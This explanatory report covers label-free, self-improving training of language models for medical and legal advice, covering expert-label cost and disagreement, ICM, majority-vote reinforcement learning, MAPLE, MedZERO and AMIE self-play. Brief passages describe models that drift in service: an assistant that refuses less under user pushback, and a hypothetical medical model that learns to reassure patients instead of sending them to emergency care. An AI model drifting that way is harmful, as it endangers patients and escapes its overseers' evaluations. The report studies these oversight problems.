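# Self-improving language models for medical and legal advice: training and oversight when expert labels are costly

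## What label-free training is, and why expert labels are scarce in medicine and law

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Label-free training is further training of a language model on a task without expert labels for that task. An expert label is a qualified doctor's or lawyer's judgement of one answer, for example that the advice is right or that it could hurt someone. Instead of expert labels, the developer uses a cheaper training signal, such as the model's agreement with itself over repeated attempts, a simulated client, a retrieved document or a program that checks formal rules. This is appealing for medical and legal advice because it saves professional time. The worry is that it leaves out the experts who can tell a good answer from a bad one, when the people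 who need the advice often cannot.

### Where expert labels enter training

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed it an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can plausibly continue a discharge letter or a lease, but it has no particular tendency to answer a person's question well.

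Post-training gives it that tendency. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers to the kind of question they care about. For medicine or law, they would like a professional to write or check those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If *x* is a question, *y* the model's answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward, training raises the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over many questions and answers. The procedure is much the same wherever *r* comes from, so a bad source of reward can go unnoticed for a long time.

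Rewards in reinforcement learning have two standard sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers usually fit a second model to those ratings so that it can score far more answers than people could read. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Developers of a medical or legal model use expert labels as example answers and ratings during training, and again to test the finished model.

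Label-free training uses neither the examples nor the ratings. *SIMIT* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines it narrowly as training in which all supervision comes from the model itself, with no known answers, externally specified checks or human preferences. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more broadly, allowing any reward that needs no human-provided answers, including rewards from outside the model. The best-known method is the majority vote, which samples several answers to a question, treats the most frequent as correct, and rewards the attempts that match it. The verdict on each attempt is then a self-generated label. The broader definition is more useful for advice because a retrieved guideline can contradict the model, while a majority vote draws only on the model's own answers.

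The term "label-free" can mislead, though. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that several such methods have matched fine-tuning on true labels, but it calls the whole training pipeline semi-supervised. The model has usually already learned from human ratings on other tasks before label-free training begins. Researchers also needed true labels to show that the methods matched, so a developer who removes experts from training still needs them for testing.

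### Three meanings of self-improvement

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly improves its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The definition allows outside helpers, such as teacher models and verifiers, as long as the loop runs automatically. It doesn't specify when the model's weights change relative to testing and use, which matters at least as much as the method for anyone overseeing an advice service.

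When label-free training takes place before release, the developer finishes training, freezes the weights, tests the model and puts it into service. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) treats this as a limitation, because a frozen model cannot adapt to what it encounters in use. It makes oversight easier, however, because testers examine the same model that patients or tenants will use. The problem is that the training signal can reward errors. If the model gives an outdated dose limit in most of its attempts, a majority vote will reward that limit. The result is a shared error, a mistake that recurs in the same direction across many questions. Agreement among the model's answers cannot expose this error, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the training process.

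Companies ordinarily update commercial models by retraining them between releases. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes it, a company collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version, evaluates it and then deploys it, and users talk to a fixed model in the meantime. After each update, the old test results no longer show how the model performs. Even if clinicians graded version 3 carefully, version 4 may correct ten of its mistakes and add a new one, so somebody must decide how much of the expert grading to repeat for each version. Companies also train on data from the service, so a new version may have been trained on cases that experts once used for testing.

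When a model keeps learning in service, its weights change while people are using it, too quickly for a test to describe any one version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Some users push back when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations the assistant refuses less and less, though nobody has attacked it. A medical model could change in a similar way. Patients dislike being told to go to an emergency department tonight and respond better to reassurance, so a model that updates on their responses would send fewer of them. If a patient then came to harm, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training or the later learning was at fault.

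Leading language models do not currently learn while in service. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights at deployment. It considers this a good thing for now, because malicious users could otherwise teach the model to misbehave and well-meaning users could make it lose its earlier training. However, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, propose a system that extracts lessons from users' interactions with a deployed model and writes them into its weights.

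The same technique can appear under more than one of these headings. A developer can run majority-vote training before release, between releases or on live questions, and the oversight problem changes with the timing. A service's answers can also change while the model's weights stay fixed. If the service looks up guidelines, it will answer differently when someone replaces one. This is easier to undo than a change to the weights, because the operator can restore the old document, while nobody yet has a reliable way to remove one unwanted behavior from a model's weights.

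### Why expert labels are scarce

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the label by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the program. It can do this at almost no cost, as many times as training requires. According to He and colleagues, much of the recent progress in models' reasoning comes from such rewards, and the cost of human supervision is the obstacle to going further. A program can also check part of some legal advice. For example, it can count the days to a deadline once someone has settled which rule applies and when a notice arrived, but settling those two things is most of the lawyer's work. In medicine, no program can check the answer to a question like "is this headache serious?"

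So a professional has to read the answer, and that takes time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers spent 242 hours making about 3,070 judgements of model-written work on 30 legal tasks. At $1,000 an hour for those from large firms and $125 an hour for the rest, their time was worth around $48,500, or about $16 a judgement. Scoring against a rubric (a list of criteria fixed in advance) took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for choosing the better of two answers. Comparison is faster, but it shows only which answer is better, and both may be dangerous. A large developer can pay for enough review to ease some of this scarcity, but a clinic or a tenants' charity cannot. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for the company.

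Experts also disagree, so a single expert's label is not always reliable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed gradings from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In 22.5% of 29,511 cases, the physicians split on whether a response met a given criterion. Very little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the answer predicted it well. The physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. This is mildly reassuring for detecting gross errors, but the study measured quality by the same physicians' grades, so some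 of the pattern follows from the method.

Raw agreement rates can overstate how consistently experts judge answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed on whether an answer was correct in 80% to 89% of cases, depending on which model had written it. But some of those models were weak. Only 13.6% of one model's answers counted as correct, so two doctors who rejected nearly everything it wrote would have agreed nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The physicians' average kappa was about 0.61.

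Lawyers are no more consistent. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether a court had applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.33, and a third annotator had to rule on 339 disputed cases. That task was designed to be hard, but experts also disagree in exam marking, which is more routine. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that ends at 18. An older American study in the same review found a reliability of 0.58 for one law professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of seventeen, so averaging improves reliability but costs seventeen times as much.

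Some disagreement in law is between defensible answers. Nagl notes that German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from the model answer. Labeling one solution correct and the rest wrong would misrepresent such a question.

The right answer also depends on who is asking. Whether an adult may take ibuprofen for a sore back depends on their kidneys, other medicines and whether they are pregnant. Whether a tenant must leave in two weeks depends on the country, often the state or city, the type of tenancy and how the landlord served the notice. An expert who grades the answer without these facts has to guess them, and experts guess differently. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.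 Collecting the facts before grading should therefore help, though perhaps not by much, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only around 3% of the variation in disagreement. A label for one patient or city is also little help in grading advice for another.

Labels also go out of date when medical bodies revise guidelines, courts overturn precedents or legislatures move deadlines. Nagl reports that the European Union recently postponed its AI Act's duties for certain high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A lawyer who approved an answer with the earlier date was correct at the time, but training on that label now would teach the model an error.

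Outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered or the tenant kept the flat, are a poor substitute for expert labels. The service usually never learns the outcome, and when it does, the result may come months later and reveal little about the advice. A reward based on outcomes would also partly reward luck. Most sore throats get better whatever the advice. In litigation, *JudgmentBench* points out, a strong brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favours its side.

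### How many people already ask, and two services as examples

Many people already ask chatbots for medical advice, even though expert labels are scarce. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of the users called the information unhelpful, but this measures satisfaction, not accuracy. OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week. Its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that about seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, when a second opinion is hardest to get.

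Legal use is less common but no longer marginal. For JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, researchers surveyed 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot about it, and only 6% of these users relied on the chatbot alone. Tenancy deposits, evictions and rent disputes were prominent in the conversations that some of them shared. The researchers do not yet know whether people act on what they read or how their disputes then turn out. Robert (2026) reports in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that chatbots have led some clients to expect a particular outcome before they see a lawyer, and that an employment lawyer in Ontario has had to talk clients out of legally invalid claims.

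Two invented services illustrate the scale of these problems. The patient service answers 10,000 questions a month about symptoms and medicines, such as whether a child who had paracetamol two hours ago can now have ibuprofen. It can afford to have clinicians grade 400 answers a month, or 4% of the total. The tenant service answers 2,000 questions a month about notices and deadlines, such as whether a deadline is counted from the day a landlord tapes a notice to the door. It can afford to have lawyers grade 150 answers a month, or 7.5%.

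Both budgets cover less than they appear to. If the patient service wants two clinicians to grade each answer, its 400 grades cover 200 answers, and the clinicians would disagree on about 45 of them at the rate found in HealthBench. The service must also divide the grades between training and testing, because an answer used to train the model can't fairly test it. For the tenant service, 150 grades would take a lawyer just under 12 hours at the *JudgmentBench* pace, and all 2,000 would take about 158 hours, roughly a working month. But the lawyers in that study had a rubric that other experts had written for each task. A lawyer grading an answer to a tenant's question without such a rubric must first find the local rule. If the service covers ten jurisdictions, 150 grades a month come to an average of 15 for each.

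## Training a model on its own agreement

A developer without expert labels can train a model to make its answers to different questions consistent with each other, or to give mostly the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Each method has produced large gains on some tasks. Both rely on knowledge from pretraining, so the results depend heavily on what the pretraining text contained.

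### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which fine-tunes a pretrained model on true-or-false labels that the model has produced itself. The developer supplies a list of claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "answer A is more helpful than answer B". ICM searches for the set of labels that fit together best, using this score:

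*U*(*D*) = α · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*D* is the list of claims with their labels, and *P*(*D*) is the mutual predictability of those labels. To compute it, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is at most zero, and is close to zero when the labels follow a pattern the model recognises, such as whether each claim is medically true.

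*I*(*D*) measures logical inconsistency by counting the pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example that two different answers to one question cannot both be true. The formula counts each such pair twice. Without this term, the search could label every claim true, which would make the labels easy to predict but useless. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Wen and colleagues started α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

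Take four claims about babies at high risk of food allergy:

1. They should not eat peanut before the age of three.
2. They should start eating peanut foods in their first year.
3. Delaying egg helps to prevent egg allergy.
4. Eating a food early can build tolerance to it.

Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other. Paediatricians used to advise waiting, but current guidelines favour an early start. The table compares three ways to label the claims. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity each row uses the same probability for all four labels.

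| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α · *P*(*D*) | *I*(*D*) | *U*(*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true (current advice) | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.8 | −44.6 | 2 | −46.6 |
| True, false, true, false (old advice) | 0.7 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |

The current advice scores highest only because this imaginary model predicts those labels most confidently. The old advice is just as free of contradictions. If most of the pretraining text dated from the years when doctors advised waiting, the model might assign 0.9 to the old labels instead, and ICM would then train it on outdated advice.

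The contradiction in the second row reduces the score by only 2 points, about as much as lowering one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.86. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

The number of possible labellings doubles with every claim, so ICM searches for a good one instead of scoring them all. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, strongly preferring unlabelled claims that share a logical rule with labelled ones, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels. It then checks for contradictions. Suppose claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, but claim 1 started with a random "true" and the model now labels claim 2 "true" as well. ICM tries the combinations that the rule allows and keeps the one with the highest score. If that is "false"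 for claim 1 and "true" for claim 2, the new label stays and the random one is replaced.

After the repair, the program keeps the change if it improves the score. If the score falls, the program still keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the start, it would accept a loss of 2 points 82% of the time. Accepting some losses helps the search escape from poor early labels. The search can also return to claims it has already labelled, and it needed between two and four steps per claim.

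### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models. In TruthfulQA, the model judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In GSM8K verification, it judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two responses. In the fourth task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table shows test accuracy after training on labels from three sources.

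| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K verification | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are the known answers, except in Alpaca, where they are individual annotators' judgements. So ICM roughly matched training on correct answers and beat training on ordinary human preferences. The researchers thought this looked too good to be true, so they removed the labels from the data file and reran the method. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code.

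On author gender, the people the researchers recruited were right only 60% of the time, against about 80% for ICM. This shows that a model can be more accurate than the people labelling its data. The same may not be true of doctors or lawyers, who have years of training in the judgements they make, unlike people asked to guess a blogger's gender. TruthfulQA is the closest of the four tasks to medical advice, but it tests common misconceptions, and the model may have seen many of them debunked in its training data. None of the tasks required a judgement about a particular patient or client.

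One control experiment raises a concern about using ICM for advice. Wen and colleagues took the correct labels and added random errors until they were as inaccurate as ICM's. Models trained on these labels did worse than models trained on ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes are not random and won't average out over many examples, and some may be shared errors.

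Wen and colleagues also trained two general assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, using a different reward model (a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning) for each. They trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM, and the other on human labels of the standard that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored their answers, so no person graded them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues had reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their announcement of the method, that an assistant built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart.

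A developer deciding when to pay for labels can learn more from the scores of the reward models themselves. With Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average in a standard test. But training on 5,000 human labels worked better than training on 5,000 ICM labels, and on two difficult parts of the test it produced 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. The patient service, with 400 grades a month, is nearer to the smaller budget. But its grades come from clinicians and would concern the questions its own patients ask, so the comparison may undervalue them.

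These results date from 2025, and later work has been less encouraging. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three difficulties that real tasks are likely to have, and found no technique that performed reliably on all of them. Some datasets had a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. In a set of medical answers, for instance, a method might separate confident answers from hesitant ones instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. Other datasets had very uneven numbers of true and false claims, or questions that the model had no way to answer. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the conspicuous features impaired every method tested and that the methods were often overconfident on questions of value.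 Combining several predictors helped only partly. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because they used idealised data.

### Local protocols and clients' priorities

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right choice, but the instructions asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The model can label poems consistently using its own idea of a good poem, but it cannot learn a particular reader's taste by making its labels consistent.

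Training a model on its own agreement can't teach it a local protocol or a personal preference it has never seen. If a clinic wants patients to call its night line before they go to hospital, a model that hasn't seen this rule will produce answers that agree on what clinics generally recommend. The same applies to a tenant who would rather leave quietly with a good reference than fight for the deposit. Agreement training may even make the problem worse, because the model learns to give the usual advice more consistently.

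The model wasn't given the rule in the sun test, but a clinic can write its rule down. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to label which of two answers better follows a set of written principles, while people check that the model interprets the principles as intended. A service could do this with a protocol, but it has to ask each individual about their own priorities.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) shows how well the method can work on the values of groups. On GlobalOpinionQA, which concerns public opinion in different countries, ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the true labels. Accuracy rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. A model has presumably read a good deal about opinion in all five countries, but it has read nothing about what a particular tenant wants.

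### Majority-vote reinforcement learning

ICM needs claims that the model can label true or false. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a form of majority-vote training for questions with a short final answer. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program finds the most common of the 64 final answers. The program keeps only 32 of the attempts for training and gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it does not. The process repeats with new attempts from the changed model.

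Training raised the score of one model with 7 billion weights from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. In another experiment, the trained model's average attempt beat the original model's majority vote by more than 20 percentage points. The model can surpass the first round of votes because the votes it learns from improve as it does.

The method worked on AIME even though the most frequent answer was correct for only 37% of the questions at the start. Despite this, 92% of the rewards were correct, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers up to 999, and the weak model's mistakes were scattered across them. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of attempts on average. When it was wrong, most of the other attempts were wrong too, and rightly received no reward.

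Such luck is much less likely with advice, because its questions often have only a few possible answers. If 40% of attempts at a four-option question choose the same wrong option, 30% choose the right one and 15% choose each of the others, the majority vote gives the wrong reward to 70% of the attempts. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a notice is valid, a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. This may help explain why TTRL changed the six main models' scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by only −1.4 to +4.9 points.

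Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL fails when the model lacks the necessary prior knowledge. When they divided a set of mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty, a small model gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can earn rewards and so gain votes from one round to the next. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

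A more basic obstacle for an advice service is that a page of advice about a feverish child has no single answer to count. The developer could reduce each page to "go to hospital tonight" or "wait until morning" and take a vote on that, but the vote would not cover the rest of the advice, including the dose.

### MAPLE and its hidden answer key

In *MAPLE*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) adapted TTRL to medical exam questions. They argue that the most frequent line of reasoning may not be clinically correct, because all the attempts come from the same model and can share its misconceptions. MAPLE therefore weights the votes. A judge model, Med-PRM, scores every step of each attempt, and the lowest step score becomes the attempt's overall score. A formula converts this score into a weight between 0 and 1, and the answer with the greatest total weight becomes the label. For example, if three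 attempts choose answer A with weights of 0.2 each and two choose B with weights of 0.8 and 0.9, B wins by 1.7 to 0.6. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU-Med contain exam-style questions, while in DDXPlus the model has to give a diagnosis from a list of symptoms.

| Training and choice of final answer | MedQA | MedMCQA | DDXPlus | MMLU-Med |
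|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, majority vote | 68.25 | 60.00 | 74.00 | 83.33 |
| Plain TTRL | 69.84 | 62.00 | 73.00 | 85.71 |
| No extra training, judge chooses | 71.43 | 63.00 | 79.00 | 78.70 |
| MAPLE, majority vote | 68.25 | 63.00 | 78.00 | 90.48 |
| MAPLE, judge chooses | 73.02 | 66.00 | 83.00 | 85.19 |

Plain TTRL changed medical scores only slightly, from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.4. MAPLE's main results show larger gains, between 1.9 and 9 points over the untrained model's majority vote, but part of that comes from letting the judge choose the final answer. When a majority vote chose it instead, MAPLE gained nothing on MedQA. The results are also noisy, as the percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 100 to 130 questions. At that size, the best MedQA result is about six more correct answers than the untrained model gave.

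Fan and colleagues describe the method as needing no additional supervised annotations. That is true of the final stage of training, but the judge was trained on labels made with an answer key. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained it on 10,178 questions from MedQA's training set and 500 each from MedMCQA, MMLU and PubMedQA. A larger language model, given the correct exam answer and retrieved medical documents, marked each reasoning step as right or wrong. The dataset cost less than $20, but only because other people had already written thousands of questions and answers. Three of MAPLE's four benchmarks come from the same collections as the judge's training questions. The fourth, DDXPlus, does not, so the gain on it is better evidence that the method works on new material. A developer of the tenant service would be unlikely to find 10,000 answered questions about local notice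 periods.

The judge, Med-PRM, is also rather inaccurate. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into medical reasoning, had 86 physicians review the results, and tested whether judge models could find the faulty steps. Med-PRM caught 83.8% of them but also flagged many correct steps, and scored 56.1 out of 100 on a measure that counts both kinds of mistake. False alarms are especially damaging in MAPLE because one low step score lowers the score of the whole attempt.

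Zheng and colleagues trained a judge of similar size on their own physician-reviewed data. It scored 86.6, helped by a test that contained the same kinds of inserted error as its training data. The physicians' review raised the share of faulty steps that the judge caught by 6.55 points and cut the share of error-free attempts that it wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%. The judge still caught only 68.8% of omitted safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. A patient would not notice an omitted check, such as a failure to ask about kidney disease before recommending ibuprofen.

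### What the theory guarantees

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers an explanation of why training on agreement can improve accuracy. It centers on the coherence of a complete set of answers, one for each question. With the questions in any order, coherence is the sum of the log probabilities that the pretrained model assigns to each answer given the earlier ones. ICM's mutual predictability is a similar measure, but it conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

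The most coherent set of answers can differ from the answers that look best individually. In the paper's example, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a probability of only 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair.

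The main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns a developer with *N* correct labels and plenty of unlabelled questions. The developer chooses the set of answers that best matches the labels, after subtracting a penalty for sets that the pretrained model finds improbable. With probability 1 − δ, and leaving out a small correction, the accuracy of the chosen set is at least

*A* − √(2*L*/*N*) + √(2/(*NL*)) · (*H* − *K*)

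*L* is log₂(1/δ), which grows as the developer demands more certainty. The other quantities refer to the data-generating distribution, the process that produces the answers counted as correct. *A* is the average accuracy of answer sets drawn from this distribution, *H* measures how varied those sets are, and *K* measures how far the pretrained model's probabilities are from the distribution. Only *K* depends on the choice of pretrained model, so the guarantee is strongest for the model whose probabilities are closest to the distribution.

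The theorem makes the demanding assumption that *L* is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the pretrained model. Describing about 660 answers takes 100 bits, even if the model gives each one a probability of 90%. *L* would then have to be far above 100. Because of the second term alone, the theorem would guarantee nothing unless *N* were well above 200, so the tenant service's 150 labels a month would be too few.

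The paper acknowledges other limits. The theorem is about maximising a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, so it does not show that coherence is the best choice in ordinary cases. The researchers did not compare coherence directly with alternatives. The theorem also assumes that some correct labels are available. The paper offers only a conjecture with a heuristic argument for training on coherence alone.

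Its experiments also suggest a practical difficulty. Over 40 rounds of coherence optimisation, a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. But accuracy averaged 45.9% at each run's best round, typically around round 20. Some of that difference is luck in picking the best round, but stopping at a good round would still have helped, and a developer needs correct labels to identify one.

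For medical and legal advice, the theorem's greatest limitation is that it counts an answer as accurate if it matches the data-generating distribution, whether or not the answer is correct. If that distribution consists of text recommending an outdated dose, a model that repeats the dose is perfectly accurate. The theorem therefore offers no protection when the pretraining data are wrong. It also helps little when the data are thin. According to the paper, the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large if the unlabelled questions come from a niche that the supervised examples barely cover. One town's eviction rules could easily be such a niche.

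*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* answers the objection that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. It argues that most coherent falsehoods contradict the pretraining data, so the model assigns them a low probability from the start, but it leaves open whether this is always enough to single out the truth. The argument is fairly convincing for conspiracy theories, which most published text contradicts. It is much weaker for a guideline that changed last month, because almost all the training data on the subject supports the old version.

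## Training a model on checks from outside itself

If a model has learned an outdated guideline, training on agreement tends to preserve the error, but comparing the model's answers with the new guideline might correct it. Developers can base rewards on retrieved documents, simulated patients or clients, written rubrics and programs that check formal rules. All of these still need some expert work, such as choosing the documents or writing the rubric, but developers can reuse that work for thousands of answers. These checks cover only part of what makes advice good, and training pushes the model towards that part.

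### Retrieved evidence

*MedZERO* (2026) adds a check against retrieved evidence to the majority vote. It trains two models in turn, an Examiner and a Reasoner. The Examiner writes medical questions, each with a set of possible answers, and proposes new facts for a medical database. The Reasoner looks up facts in the database or on the web and writes a free-form answer without seeing the options. A separate model matches the answer to an option, so a program can count votes even though the answers are worded differently. Training uses only questions on which 30% to 80% of the Reasoner's answers agree, because the rest are probably too easy, too hard or badly posed.

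The Reasoner's reward for each attempt is

*m* + β · *g*

Here *m* is the usual majority-vote reward of 1 or 0, *g* measures how well the retrieved evidence supports the attempt's reasoning, and β sets the weight of the evidence.

Suppose the Reasoner is asked four times when a baby at high risk of allergy should first eat peanut. Three answers give the old advice to wait, each with a support score of 0.2 out of 1, and one gives the current advice, with a score of 0.9. If β is 0.5, the old advice earns 1.1 and the current advice 0.45, so training still favours the old advice. With these invented scores, the evidence would outweigh the vote only if β were above about 1.43. Retrieval can also help because a model that reads the new guideline before answering may change its vote.

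With a base model of 4 billion parameters, MedZERO raised the average of six medical test scores from 12.9% to 35.6%, while the best rival self-training method reached 21.2%. With 8 billion parameters, the average rose from 34.9% to 53.6%, against 43.7% for the best rival. Most of the larger model's lead comes from MedBrowseComp, a 50-question test of medical web research on which MedZERO scored 46% and the rival 4%. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 9.9 points to 2.8. The smaller model's results are also less impressive than its average suggests, because its 33.5% on PubMedQA is about what random guessing would achieve on questions with three possible answers.

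Access to evidence doesn't explain all of the improvement. With web search and a medical database, the untrained small model averaged 22.2% on the five scores other than MedBrowseComp, and the trained model averaged 33.5%. The trained model's average rose to 38.3% when the researchers removed web search, so more evidence is not always better.

Some of the evidence is not really external either, because MedZERO permanently stores the Examiner's proposed facts if they accompany a question that passes the agreement filter. The filter seems to select useful facts, since storing every proposed fact gave a lower average (29.8%), but it doesn't test whether they are true. A false fact that gets through can later count as support for a false answer. *MedZERO* acknowledges that errors may accumulate in this way and warns against using the system for diagnosis or treatment.

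Retrieval also fails when the model doesn't look anything up. In *LRAS*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 705 Chinese legal questions that a model with access to search had answered wrongly. It had searched in only 202 cases, and searching corrected 58 of them. In another example, a model invented a one-year deadline and a reason for it. Zhou and colleagues then trained models to search when they needed to, but the reward compared final answers with known correct ones, so the training still needed labels.

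Retrieved evidence works best for questions that an authoritative document answers directly, such as the maximum dose of a medicine or the length of a notice period. A qualified person has to choose the documents and remove superseded ones. Even then, an answer can accurately reflect a document that doesn't apply to the case, for example because the patient has kidney disease or the tenant's city has different rules.

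### Simulated patients and clients

Often the missing information is something the patient hasn't mentioned. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AMIE, a Google model that learned to take a medical history partly through self-play, or practising by talking to itself. Given the name of a disease, AMIE used web searches to write a patient's story. It then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. AMIE also played a critic who knew the diagnosis and commented on the doctor's performance, and the doctor tried again with the same patient. After two revisions, the researchers fine-tuned AMIE on the improved conversations, and the new version began another round. Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

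No doctor had to label these cases, because each one started from its diagnosis. But nothing in the loop tests whether real patients with the disease would give similar accounts. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients did not cover the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motivations. AMIE's training also used human work from outside self-play, including 89,027 transcripts of real medical visits and more than 11,000 exam questions with answers.

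Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in typed consultations with actors, using 149 scenarios. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, although the doctors were not used to consulting by text chat. This comparison tested the finished system, so it does not show how much self-play contributed. To examine self-play, the researchers had AMIE grade conversations from before and after they were revised in response to criticism, and it favoured the revised versions. This evidence is weaker because the same model wrote, criticised and graded the conversations.

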